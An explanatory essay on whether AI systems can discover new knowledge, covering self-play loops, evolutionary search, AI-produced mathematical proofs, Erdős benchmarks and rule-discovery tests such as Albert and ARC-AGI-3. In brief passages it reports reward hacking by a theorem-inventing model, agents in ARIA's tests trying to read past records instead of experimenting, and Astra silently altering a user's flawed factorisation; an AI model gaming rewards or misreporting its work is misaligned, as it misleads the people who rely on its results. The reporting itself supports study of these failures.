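The reward is highest when half of the answers agree, which should mean that the question is neither too easy nor too hard. There is also a penalty for writing questions that are too similar. The average scores on tests of mathematics, with each round taking 15 training steps, were:

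| Weights | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

After three rounds of self-play, the largest of these models did about as well as it did after training on problems with human answers, which raised its score to 49.0. Self-play followed by that training raised it as high as 51.3. But most of the improvement from self-play came in the first round, and every model later fell below its peak.

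One likely reason is that the answers got worse. The researchers used GPT-4o as the judge and found that the majority answer was right for 79% of questions after the first round, 69% after the second and 63% after the third. The reward contributes to this because it favours questions on which the solver's answers vary, and a majority vote is least reliable on those. *Program-Verified Self-Evolution for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports a similar fall, from 72% to 61% over three rounds, in VisPlay, a system that generates questions about images.

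The loop also runs out of new material. In *When Updating Stops Being Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) ran R-Zero for 15 rounds. After each round, they trained a small model on the questions and answers, then measured how much harder the next round's were for it to predict. This measure of novelty reached zero at round 3. Accuracy peaked at round 4 and clearly declined from round 9. They found the same pattern in five other methods, and used the measure to decide when to stop. However, the measure doesn't separate useful novelty from noise, since random text is also hard to predict. *R-Diverse* (2026) describes another problem, in which questions look different but require the same skills.

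Some loops have kept improving for longer. *MM-Zero* (2026), which also works with images, was still improving in its fifth and last round. In *Easy Samples Are All You Need* (2026), which starts with a small amount of labelled data, the accuracy of the model's own answers rose over three rounds. Both runs were much shorter than Wang and colleagues' test, so they may have ended before a decline could appear.

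### Self-play with a perfect checker

In *Scaling Self-Play with Self-Guidance*, Bailey, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested whether catching wrong answers is enough for a model to keep learning from its own ideas. They used Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step of a proof, and started with 3,323 theorems and a model with 7 billion weights. One copy of the model invented related but easier theorems, and another tried to prove both these and the originals.

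When the inventing model's reward depended only on whether its theorems were difficult but provable, it learned to write pointless ones. Over 80% of them eventually had conclusions of the form "A or B or C", compared with under 10% of the original theorems, and the conclusions were nearly ten times as long. Practising on these extra theorems didn't help the prover with the originals. Every proof was valid, so errors in checking didn't cause the failure.

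Bailey and colleagues added a guide, a third copy of the model, which scored each invented theorem on its relevance and clarity. The full system's estimated ceiling was 7% higher than that of ordinary RL. After 200 rounds, it had solved more of the theorems than a model almost a hundred times larger solved with four attempts at each. It also solved almost 10% of the 1,346 theorems that ordinary RL never solved. The guide contributed only a little to this improvement. It raised the estimated ceiling from 65.5% to 67.1%, and the estimates could vary by about 1.1%.

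Showing the inventing model an unsolved theorem as a target made a much bigger difference. Without a target or a guide, it wrote plenty of hard theorems, but the system did no better than ordinary RL. This version is the closest to a model that explores without direction. It may have improved on theorems that the researchers didn't measure, but not on the ones they cared about. Even the full system relied on people to supply the target theorems and to rewrite the guide's instructions after seeing flaws in its output.

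*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (Chen and Li, 2026) gives a more optimistic result. It treats theorems as points in a network, with related theorems next to each other. If the network is well connected, a program that wanders through it at random and a prover that learns from each success can together increase the number of proved theorems exponentially. This is the clearest support for the idea that random exploration is enough, but it depends on assumptions about the network and the prover that may not hold in real mathematics. The result also counts every theorem equally, although such systems tend to produce artificially complicated theorems, which Chen and Li try to correct.

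A similar problem arises with experiments. *Towards Execution-Grounded Automated AI Research* (2026) used RL to train a model to propose ideas for improving AI training, which another program carried out and scored. The average score rose, but the best score did not, because the model settled on simple ideas. *Continually self-improving AI* (2026), which appears to describe the same experiment, explains that an idea scored zero if its code failed to run, so ambitious ideas probably earned less reward on average. An evolutionary search, which used the results to guide new proposals without changing the model's weights, found ideas that clearly beat the starting methods.

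### Where to add randomness

All of these loops need varied ideas, which language models are poor at producing. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) found that a model tends to repeat itself when it answers open-ended questions, and that different models give strikingly similar answers. The formula for pass@k therefore gives too high an estimate. If a hundred attempts contain only five different ideas, they are about as likely to succeed as five attempts that each try a different idea.

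The usual remedy is to raise the temperature setting, which makes unlikely tokens more likely. At a temperature of 2, for example, token probabilities of 90%, 9% and 1% would become about 70%, 22% and 7%. But this adds randomness at every token, including those where only one choice makes sense. If each token had a 1% chance of ruining an argument, fewer than 1% of 500-token arguments would avoid this.

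*Roll the dice & look before you leap* suggests adding the randomness at the start instead. In its small artificial tests, the researchers attached a random string to each input during training, then changed the string to get different outputs. This worked about as well as sampling random tokens, and sometimes better. That is plausibly because the model can choose one unusual plan and then carry it out carefully. Gwern's random pairs have a similar advantage because they vary the model's topic without disrupting its reasoning.

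*Interrupting the Loop* (Ono Filho, 2026) compared both approaches in models whose only task was to continue a text. Favouring less likely words roughly doubled the number of four-word sequences that didn't appear in the training data, but made no detectable difference to the ideas. Inserting a new subject every few hundred tokens worked better. Another model, acting as judge, rated the text 1.2 to 1.4 points higher for surprise on a ten-point scale. But the judge was easy to fool. When the inserted sentences repeated in a fixed order, the models often copied their own earlier passages, and the judge gave the copies credit for surprise and for making connections.

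Ono Filho also tried the method on a problem whose solutions can be checked reliably: packing items of different sizes, as they arrive, into as few bins as possible. Changing the subject produced three to four times as many valid and distinct packing methods, but the best one was no better than before.

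## What models have discovered, and how many attempts it took

More attempts have produced better results on the packing problem that Ono Filho used. In 2023, Google DeepMind's FunSearch, which combined a language model with an automatic checker, found packing rules that beat the standard ones. By late 2026, models had also answered mathematical questions that people had failed to answer for decades. It is harder to find out how many attempts those answers took, because most came from companies that seldom publicise their failures.

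### Evolutionary search

FunSearch never changes the model's weights. It looks for a good program by repeating four steps:

1. It picks a few programs from a store, favouring those with high scores, and puts them in the model's prompt.
2. The model writes a new version.
3. A computer runs the new version and scores the result.
4. If the program works, it goes into the store and can appear in later prompts.

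People supply the first program and the scoring rule. The loop resembles Gwern's daydreaming, except that it scores each program with a calculation instead of relying on a critic's opinion. Every prompt contains programs that have already done well, so the variation isn't strictly random and the search can build on its successes.

One of FunSearch's best-known results concerns cap sets. A grid with eight dimensions and three positions along each has 3^8 = 6,561 points, and a cap set is a collection of these points with no three in a line. The largest known cap set in this grid had 496 points until FunSearch found one with 512. A computer can check the answer in a moment, but a search of this kind took on the order of a million samples from the language model.

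AlphaEvolve, which DeepMind announced in 2025, uses stronger models, edits longer programs and needs only thousands of samples. DeepMind tried it on more than 50 open mathematical problems, and it matched the best known answer on about 75% of them and beat it on about 20%. The improved answers are consequences that nobody had derived, the second of the four grades of new knowledge. The method needs a program that can score each candidate, but most open problems ask for a proof of a general statement, as Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) point out in *FrontierMath Erdős*.

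### The unit distance conjecture

In 1946, the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points on a plane can be exactly one unit apart. A row of evenly spaced points gives n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Erdős found more pairs in the grid by choosing a longer distance. A point inside a large grid has four neighbours at distance 1 but sixteen at distance √65, because 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7². If we shrink the grid until √65 becomes 1, we get about 8n pairs.

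Multiplying 65 by 17 doubles the number of neighbours again, but longer distances require bigger grids. The best grids therefore have only slightly more than n pairs:

n^(1 + C / log log n)

C is a constant and log log n grows without limit, so the extra part of the exponent shrinks towards zero. Erdős conjectured that the extra part must shrink towards zero for every arrangement of points. The best proven upper limit, a constant times n^(4/3), is much higher and dates from 1984.

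In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had disproved the conjecture. For infinitely many values of n, some arrangement of n points has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number. The model's proof gave no value for δ, but Will Sawin of Princeton soon showed that 0.014 works. According to ScienceAlert, his arrangements start to have more pairs than the grid only at around 10^2,000,000 points, so the result has no practical use.

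The proof relies on algebraic number theory. Points on a grid can stand for numbers of the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1. These Gaussian integers have their own prime factors, which explain why 65 works so well. Number theorists study many larger number systems of this kind. Alon, Bloom and colleagues, in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture*, give a simplified version of the proof, which goes roughly like this:

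1. Take a larger number system in which each number corresponds to a list of f complex numbers.
2. Find many numbers in it whose entries all have size exactly 1.
3. Collect all the numbers in the system whose entries stay below a certain size, and keep only one entry of each. Since a complex number is a point on a plane, this gives a set of points on a plane.
4. Adding a number from step 2 moves a point by exactly one unit, so each of those numbers creates many unit distances.
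5. Repeat this with larger and larger f.

If the construction gives at most A^f points and at least B^f pairs, where B is larger than A and neither depends on f, then the exponent is at least log B / log A, which is greater than 1 for every f. With the made-up values A = 100 and B = 110, this bound would be about 1.02. In the simplified proof, it exceeds 1 by about 6 × 10^−38, but any fixed amount above 1 disproves the conjecture.

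The hard part is keeping A and B fixed as f grows. This requires a sequence of ever larger number systems in which a prime such as 101 splits into more and more factors, but the numbers don't become too thinly spread. Number theorists have known how to build such sequences, called infinite class field towers, since the 1960s. The model enlarged the number system while using the same primes, whereas Erdős had used more primes in a fixed system.

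OpenAI chose the problem by testing the model on a collection of Erdős problems, but its announcement doesn't give the collection's size. The model was general-purpose, with no special training for mathematics. Alon and colleagues say that it produced the mathematics "in one shot" and that people then improved the presentation using Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant. "One shot" describes the successful run, and we can't tell from it how many other runs there were. Outside mathematicians checked the proof, and a later project translated its 18 pages into 1.2 million lines of Lean.

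This is an impressive new combination of known ideas. The model had a problem to solve, so this differs from pairing ideas at random. In its chain of thought, it mostly looked for a counterexample, trying ideas from many areas before writing, "Number fields deserve a closer look."

### How surprising the proof was

Timothy Gowers, a Fields medalist, wrote in the companion paper that he would have recommended the result to the *Annals of Mathematics*, a leading journal, without hesitation. He first misheard the news and thought the model had proved the conjecture. He was relieved to learn that it had found a counterexample, because he could imagine a computer finding one by trying many things and getting lucky.

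To make this more precise, he suggests measuring a proof's difficulty by the hints an expert would need to find it:

difficulty = 2^k + t

Here k is the length of the hints in bits and t is the time the expert needs with them. Without the hints, she could try all 2^k possibilities. Gowers thinks three hints would have let an expert make a lot of progress: look for a counterexample, generalise the best known construction, and try number systems of increasing size while keeping the primes small. He counts the first hint as longer because most people believed the conjecture, but still guesses that the total length is fairly short.

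By this measure, a model missing ten bits needs about a thousand tries, and one missing thirty needs about a billion. A thousandfold increase in attempts therefore makes up for only ten more bits. Training can instead give a model enough knowledge to need fewer hints. Gowers says he is speculating, and he expects models to soon solve problems that nobody can dismiss as easier than they looked.

Daniel Litt, one of the mathematicians who checked the proof, calls it the first result produced autonomously by an AI that he finds exciting in itself. He suggests that people missed it because they believed the wrong answer, or because few people working on the problem knew the relevant number theory. Sawin adds that any single larger number system gives almost exactly Erdős's old bound, so a mathematician who tried one would see no reason to try a sequence of them. Jacob Tsimerman had looked for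 a counterexample and thought of increasing the size, but found the idea "very scary" because it so often fails.

Another of the mathematicians, Melanie Matchett Wood, believes that the group who wrote the companion paper could have found a counterexample in about the time they spent studying the model's. But nobody had any reason to bring them together to look for one. In her view, the model's advantage was having the right knowledge and trying to find one. Arul Shankar goes further and credits current models with "original ingenious ideas".

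### Why Erdős problems suit models

Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the disproof as the first historically significant proof from an AI model, and says that related techniques solved other important problems within days. One reason Erdős's problems suit AI is that Thomas Bloom, a co-author of the companion paper, has collected 1,217 of them on a website, of which 652 were still unsolved in September 2026. OpenAI and others can run a model on this long list of clearly stated questions without knowing in advance which are easy. Litt says that the best autonomous AI mathematics has come from working through whole lists of problems, while people choose a few questions and try to understand them deeply.

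Many of the problems also turned out to be easy. Adamczewski and Bloom say that mathematicians had forgotten many of those that AI solved, and that small changes to well-known techniques were enough to solve them. The unit distance problem, however, was famous. The model met the four conditions that Bloom thinks were needed to find its answer: spending a lot of time on the problem, trying to disprove the conjecture, believing in generalising the old construction, and knowing enough number theory to finish.

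An old list of problems also makes it easy to mistake a search result for a discovery. In October 2025, an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but the model had only found solutions already in the literature, according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem*. Finding them was still useful to anyone who didn't know the solutions.

### Sixty-eight problems at a fixed price

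Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has come closest to measuring what more attempts achieve. Bloom picked 68 conjectures that he considered especially difficult and interesting, all of them open in August 2026. A model got one attempt to prove or disprove each conjecture in Lean, with a budget of $300 and 72 hours of working time. It could run code and consult 476,000 older mathematics papers, but had no internet access or human help.

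Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports that a pre-release version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems. GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none. Astra also disproved a third conjecture during the same run, but it spent $405 because the program used the wrong prices and let it exceed the $300 limit. Adamczewski and Bloom therefore didn't count that solution. Astra's failed attempts actually cost $545 to $572 each. Because they failed even with the extra money, the 3% success rate at $300 is more reliable.

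Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with bigger budgets. Across all attempts, including the original run, the results were:

| Conjecture | Result | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74 | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |
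| 56 others | Unsolved | 0 of 172 | None |

The remaining seven conjectures had at most one completed attempt each and also stayed unsolved. The whole effort cost over $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for one attempt per conjecture at $300. Spending eleven times as much produced two and a half times as many solutions and raised the cost per solved conjecture from about $10,000 to $44,000.

The successes were also concentrated in a few conjectures. About 7% of the attempts in the table succeeded. If that rate had applied to every conjecture, three attempts at each would have solved about a dozen instead of five. Extra attempts clearly helped with conjectures 548 and 571. Others like them may still be on the list, since a conjecture that Astra solves a third of the time would remain unsolved after three attempts 30% of the time. But for most of the list, the chance of success per attempt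 was probably far lower. The attempts varied in budget and setup, so they can't show exactly how success changes with the number of attempts.

The solution to Conjecture 1, for example, is an important result that nobody had derived before, but it didn't require a new branch of mathematics. The conjecture concerns sets of whole numbers in which every selection has a different sum, such as 1, 2, 4 and 8. The numbers 3, 5, 6 and 7 also work and have a smaller maximum. Erdős, who had worked on the question since he was 18, thought that the largest of n such numbers must be at least some fixed fraction of 2^n. Astra used linear algebra to prove that it can be an arbitrarily small fraction of 2^n.

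Repeated attempts at the same conjecture also produced some different arguments. After a quick look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that the six disproofs of conjecture 74 use three different arguments between them, and that the four proofs of conjecture 126 also use three. The two disproofs of conjecture 1 are essentially the same.

By 29 October, people and models had solved 17 of the 68 conjectures, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the new solutions came from a large release by OpenAI earlier that month. A stronger model may have solved conjectures in weeks that Astra would not have solved with more attempts, but we can't compare the two fairly without knowing how much computation OpenAI used.

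### Ten thousand agents and the Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. For about 90 years, mathematicians had wondered whether the speed of a smooth three-dimensional flow can grow without limit in a finite time. This is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (September 2026) announced a proof that this can happen when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid, which the official statement of the problem allows.

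OpenAI began the project on 1 September, with a model stronger than Astra. Some groups of agents tried to prove that flows stay smooth, and others tried to disprove it. About 100 agents first solved a related problem about the Euler equations, which describe fluids without viscosity. OpenAI's researchers then moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them the Euler solution. The researchers also used Codex to collect the best ideas from each group and pass them on. The successful group had around 10,000 agents working at once, and it finished about 88 hours after the first agents started. The work on Navier–Stokes used about 130 billion tokens.

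The proof came from several kinds of iteration. The agents made many attempts and built on one another's partial results, and OpenAI replaced the model with a further-trained version partway through. People chose the problem, picked the easier problem that led to it and decided which ideas to share. The proof was therefore less autonomous than the unit distance result, although the agents appear to have done most of the mathematics.

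Astra translated the result into Lean in another 17 hours, but the translation doesn't match the written paper. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that one estimate in the written paper requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the Lean version requires five and uses a different argument. They give a simpler example of how translation can hide an error. A user gave Astra an incorrect proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative for x ≥ −1, based on the wrong factors (x − 1)(x + 1)². The model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), without mentioning the change, and produced a valid Lean proof.

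Lean can therefore confirm a theorem while the paper people read contains mistakes. Bastounis and colleagues don't claim OpenAI's paper is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen believes the Lean code solves the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have found two different proofs.

The dispute over credit is harder to settle. OpenAI started work after hearing a rumour about Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University. The two had used several language models, including OpenAI's, to show that the Euler equations can break down under a smooth force. They built on years of work by Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa. OpenAI acknowledges that Alpöge and Buckmaster were first with that result. It says neither its researchers nor its agents saw the pair's work before publication.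 It also says it can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) says the case raises the question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work. The case also makes it harder to estimate what the agents did alone. In Gowers's terms, even a rumour that someone has solved a problem is a hint, because it makes a large search look worthwhile.

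On 20 November, Alpöge and Buckmaster announced a stronger result, in which the fluid breaks down with no outside force. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster than they can* (2026) reported five days later that the proof depended on a numerical certificate the two hadn't yet released.

### Proofs that nobody fully understands

In October, OpenAI published several hundred mathematical results at once. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* counts 706 significant results, and Epoch AI says the release included Lean proofs as well as papers. Even if every result is correct, we can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many problems the model failed to solve. The results also vary too much in subject and importance to all have the same grade of novelty.

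Later that month, OpenAI announced that a model had proved part of another Millennium problem. The problem is to prove that Yang–Mills theory, which physicists use to describe three of the four fundamental forces, is logically sound and rules out massless particles. The model proved only that the theory is logically sound. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that five outside physicists accepted the result on 10 November, after checking that its roughly one million lines of Lean matched the problem. They said they didn't fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, which OpenAI hadn't published.

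The proof extends a programme that Tadeusz Balaban began in the 1980s. The physicist Edward Witten thinks ten people like Balaban would have finished it by the 1990s. If he is right, much more work along a known path was enough for this proof. He expects the second part to take much longer because it has no comparable starting point.

The proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Alpöge announced on 20 November is the hardest result to classify. The hypothesis, from 1859, is about where a certain function equals zero, which determines how far the count of prime numbers can stray from a simple estimate. Alpöge chose the approach and steered the work towards a simpler version of the problem that he already understood. Claude then supplied key steps, including some Alpöge can't yet explain.

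The proof consists of 17 million lines of Lean. Independent mathematicians ran it through several proof checkers, and every step passed. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* describes the proof as certified. A later Hindustan Times report adds that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the statement at the top of the file is the Riemann hypothesis. James Maynard of Oxford was 98 or 99% certain that the proof was correct.

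Terence Tao, another Fields medallist, had said in March that a proof would probably need a new type of mathematics or an unexpected connection between two areas. Claude may therefore have helped create a new concept, which none of the earlier cases clearly involved. But mathematicians won't know until they understand the proof and separate Claude's ideas from Alpöge's.

### The missing failures

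In a 2026 lecture quoted by Adamczewski and Bloom, Tao said of AI mathematics that "Successes are announced and failures are not." According to Epoch AI, the cheapest successful attempts at its five solved conjectures cost about $1,600 in total. Reporting only those attempts would suggest that Astra solves important open problems for about $320 each, but the full cost was about 140 times higher.

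OpenAI's own cost estimate may also leave out failures. In August, before the Navier–Stokes result, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* presented ten other solutions by Astra. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find them would cost roughly $2,000. That is about $200 per problem, close to what Astra's successful attempts cost Epoch AI. If the $2,000 excludes problems that Astra tried and failed to solve, the average cost per discovery was higher.

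A few projects do report how many problems they tried. DeepMind ran a proof-writing agent on 353 statements of Erdős problems, and it solved nine, or 2.5%. The Navier–Stokes project tried all six open Millennium problems and a few others. It used about 300 billion tokens in total, more than twice what it used on Navier–Stokes alone. In the second round of First Proof, a test based on problems that mathematicians had solved but not published, at least one of four AI systems got a passing grade on seven of the ten problems. The success rate may have been so much higher because people had already solved these problems, even though they were new to the models.

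Failed attempts do little harm beyond the computing they use when a proof checker can reject them. They do more harm when people have to check the proofs. Wood warns that it will often be easier for a model to convince people that it has a proof than to produce a correct one. We can't tell from the unit distance result how often that has happened.

The successful cases all had a good checker, and people or companies chose the questions. Where experts have understood the answer, it mostly extends or combines existing mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom stress that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not find them. Litt says that in his own research, discovering what the crucial intermediate results should be is often much harder than proving them. The agents presumably had to find many such results for their longer proofs, but none of these projects tested whether a model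 could choose a worthwhile subject by itself.

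## Whether models can find rules and concepts absent from their training

In the mathematical work, the models knew the definitions and the rules of proof in advance and had to find only the answers. Scientists often have to discover the rules too. Recent models can do this by experimenting in small invented worlds, whose rules they can't have read about. It is much less clear whether they can invent a new concept, partly because a fair test is hard to build.

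### Laws that don't hold on Earth

Ant Rowstron and Aayush Chadha of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British research funder, introduce Albert in *Stress-testing AI Scientists in parallel universes* (2026). Albert is a program that uses a language model to run experiments in simulated laboratories. The researchers built five worlds, for chemistry, ecology, genetics, physics, and cause and effect. Each has three to six instruments and about five hidden laws, all very different from those on Earth.

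ARIA's *Can an AI Scientist really discover knowledge?* (2026) explains how Albert divides the work among five agents:

1. The Explorer uses the instruments to make some first observations.
2. The Theorist reads the results so far and proposes several hypotheses, some riskier than others, with an experiment for each.
3. The Director chooses which hypothesis to test next, or decides that the theory is complete and submits it.
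4. The Technician carries out the experiment.
5. The Chronicler condenses the records when they get too long for the model to read at once.

After the Explorer's turn, the other steps repeat for up to 24 hours. The model's weights never change, so everything it learns about a world has to go into its notes. ARIA ran each model three times in each world and counted the laws in the best run:

| World | GPT-5.5 | Gemini 3.5 Flash |
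|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | All 5 | 2 |
| Cause and effect | All but one | All |
| Ecology, physics and genetics | At most 3 of 5 in each | At most 3 of 5 in each |

Some laws in the last three worlds defeated every model. Scores had risen a lot over the previous six months, though.

GPT-5.5's result in chemistry is good evidence that a language model can do more than work out simple consequences of rules it has already seen, though people often argue otherwise. But the scoring was generous. It took the best of three runs, so a model that finds all the laws in a third of its runs would get a perfect score about 70% of the time. ARIA also didn't penalise wrong laws, so a theory with five correct laws and twenty false ones would have scored as well as one with only the five correct laws, even though someone in a real laboratory would have to test all 25.

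ARIA sensibly keeps the laws secret so that they don't end up in training data, but this means outsiders can't judge how strange the laws are. ARIA also raises the question of whether models that help design such worlds might accidentally make them easy for other models. It had to isolate the runs from one another because, in early tests, some agents tried to read records of previous attempts instead of doing experiments.

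A separate test measured whether extra tools would help Albert mix 40 base compounds into the best possible material. Albert lost points for each experiment. ARIA ran 50 attempts for each combination of model and setup. In some setups Albert could write its own programs, keep notes on strategy from one run to the next, or both. These additions helped surprisingly little. Albert's programs sometimes helped it find good mixtures, but in other cases it spent most of the run debugging.

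### Games without instructions

The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes a larger test of the same ability, made up of 135 simple computer games on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Players get no instructions, so they have to find out what the controls do and how to win by trying things. Later levels combine what players learned in earlier ones. The designers checked that, except in some introductory levels, random moves would almost never win.

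The score depends on how many actions the player needs. If a good human player finished a level in h actions and the model took a, then the model's score for that level is:

(h / a)²

A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. A model can earn a small bonus on a level by beating the person, but its total score can't exceed 100%.

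The foundation says that humans can solve 100% of the games, meaning that at least two of the ten people who tried each game finished it. But OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the 25 public games.

When the foundation released the test in March 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50% on one of the private sets. GPT-5.5 scored 0.43%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*, and GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in September.

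The same post gives Astra a second score, 99.9%, from a different harness. A harness is the program that shows the model each new picture of the game and passes on its moves. With the standard harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it chose to write down. The other harness also preserved its hidden reasoning between moves and summarised the history when it got too long.

Letting a model keep more of its earlier reasoning and messages makes a big difference to its score. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI complained that the standard harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move and dropped the oldest messages once the record passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI changed both settings, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize's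 results for Astra support the same conclusion.

TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that the fair comparison is between Astra's 62.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, both on the standard harness. Many reports instead used Astra's 99.9%, which came from a new harness. Astra scored 96.7% on the new harness even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than its best score on the standard one. A large part of the gap between 99.9% and 7.8% therefore has to do with memory.

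The higher score is still informative because human players remember what they were thinking a moment ago, so a harness that preserves a model's reasoning is arguably closer to the conditions they played under. Astra, on that harness and at its highest reasoning setting, needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. But the run that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, or roughly $475 for each of the 55 games in the set, while the human testers earned about $13 per game attempted, plus bonuses.

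Astra's notes suggest how it did this. It invented a shorthand for the objects in each game, the rules they followed and the moves it planned. In a third harness, where it could write and run programs, it began one game by writing a program to find paths through a maze. It then added rules for combat and for moving guards, and compared its predictions with what happened, much as a scientist tests a theory, but on a small scale.

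The rules were new to Astra, but they were built from ideas that were probably familiar to it. The designers chose ideas that nearly everyone has, such as solid objects, symmetry, gravity, bouncing and characters with goals. Each game also has fixed rules and a definite way to win. ARC Prize says the real world is more complicated and open-ended, and that it isn't claiming Astra has general human-level intelligence.

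Astra may also have practised on similar games. *ARC-AGI-3* says that models probably practised on puzzles like those in the first two versions of the test, which were static. As evidence, the paper reports that Gemini 3 used the test's code for colours correctly in its reasoning, although the prompt hadn't mentioned the code. With a self-training loop, a developer can have a model practise on millions of puzzles that it generated itself. The private games in the third version differ from the public ones to make such practice less useful. ARC Prize's post doesn't discuss whether OpenAI trained Astra on similar games.

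### Earlier failures

In the first ARC test, from 2019, solvers must infer hidden rules from a few examples, and for years the test seemed to show a basic limit of language models. The winning program of 2020 solved about 20% of the puzzles by brute-force search. Larger models and more training text did little to help, and *ARC-AGI-3* reports that models that answered without reasoning first still did poorly in March 2026.

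The breakthrough on these puzzles came with models that reason at length before they answer, beginning with OpenAI's o1 and o3. Longer attempts helped far more than additional training steps on text, which had little effect. Training and longer reasoning aren't fully separate, though, since developers use RL to teach models to reason in this way.

Some more recent predictions about what models can't do have failed too. ARC Prize expected models to need many more actions than people, even in games the models finished. It now says that once a model has understood a game, it usually plays about as efficiently as a person.

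In April 2026, *ARC-AGI-3* also said that reasoning models can automate work only in fields where they already have enough knowledge and can get exact feedback. Astra's score five months later is hard to reconcile with the first condition, unless the model had practised on a lot of similar games. The games do give exact feedback, but only when the player completes a level. This history is a reason to be careful about drawing conclusions from the failures in the rest of this section, most of which involve models far weaker than Astra.

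### Good predictions without the law

Unlike Albert and Astra, a model in ordinary training can't choose what to try next, because it only learns to predict the data it gets. Amodei's argument for longer training depends on the assumption that learning to predict well leads a model to the underlying rules. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, tested this assumption on the movement of planets.

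In the early 1600s, Johannes Kepler described the paths of the planets accurately as ellipses, but couldn't explain them. Newton later explained them with a law of gravity:

force = G × m₁ × m₂ / r²

Here m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Doubling a planet's distance from its sun cuts the force to a quarter. The law also applies to falling apples and tides, which Kepler's ellipses don't describe.

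The researchers trained a transformer on simulated orbits, and it learned to predict them very well, even in solar systems it had never seen. They then trained it a little further on a few examples of the force at points along an orbit. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, those examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces, but its predictions were poor. The formula the researchers fitted to those predictions made no physical sense, and it changed depending on which solar systems they used.

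They found something similar in the board game Othello, where different sequences of moves can lead to the same position. They gave each position a random label of 0 or 1, trained a model on a few of the labels and had it predict the rest. A model that has learned to track the board should give the same label to any two sequences that end in the same position. Instead, the models tended to group positions that allowed the same next moves, even when the boards were different.

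The likely explanation is that the models learned only what they needed for prediction. In the simulation, planets didn't pull on one another, so every orbit was a simple ellipse, and a network that had learned how planets move along ellipses wouldn't predict any better by also learning about forces. This would also explain the contrast with the networks that learned to add, for which using the rule was more efficient than storing the answers. But the explanation hasn't been settled. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026), which sets out to explain the failure, reports that it happened even with 20 billion tokens of training data and that the reason was still unclear.

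This is good evidence that a model can predict accurately without learning the underlying law, and therefore evidence against relying on more training steps alone. It is weaker evidence about systems like Albert, because the network had only seen coordinates and couldn't write out a hypothesis or move a planet to see what would happen.

### Models trained only on old texts

The most direct test of whether a model can invent a concept is to train it on text written before anyone had the concept. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, has asked whether a model trained on text up to 1911 could discover general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915.

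Five researchers have written rules for such an experiment, called the Einstein Test. A committee of experts picks a historical breakthrough, without the developers knowing in advance which one, and collects everything people knew before it. The system may learn only from this material. The team running the test then describes the problem scientists faced at the time, and the system can ask for the results of experiments. If an experiment was possible in that period, the experts provide the data. Otherwise the system may design one of its own, and the experts have it carried out. To pass, the system must reach a theory formally equivalent to the historical one, or better.

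Describing the problem without giving too much away is difficult. Even asking about gravity is a hint, in Gowers's terms, since few physicists in 1911 thought Newton's theory of gravity needed replacing.

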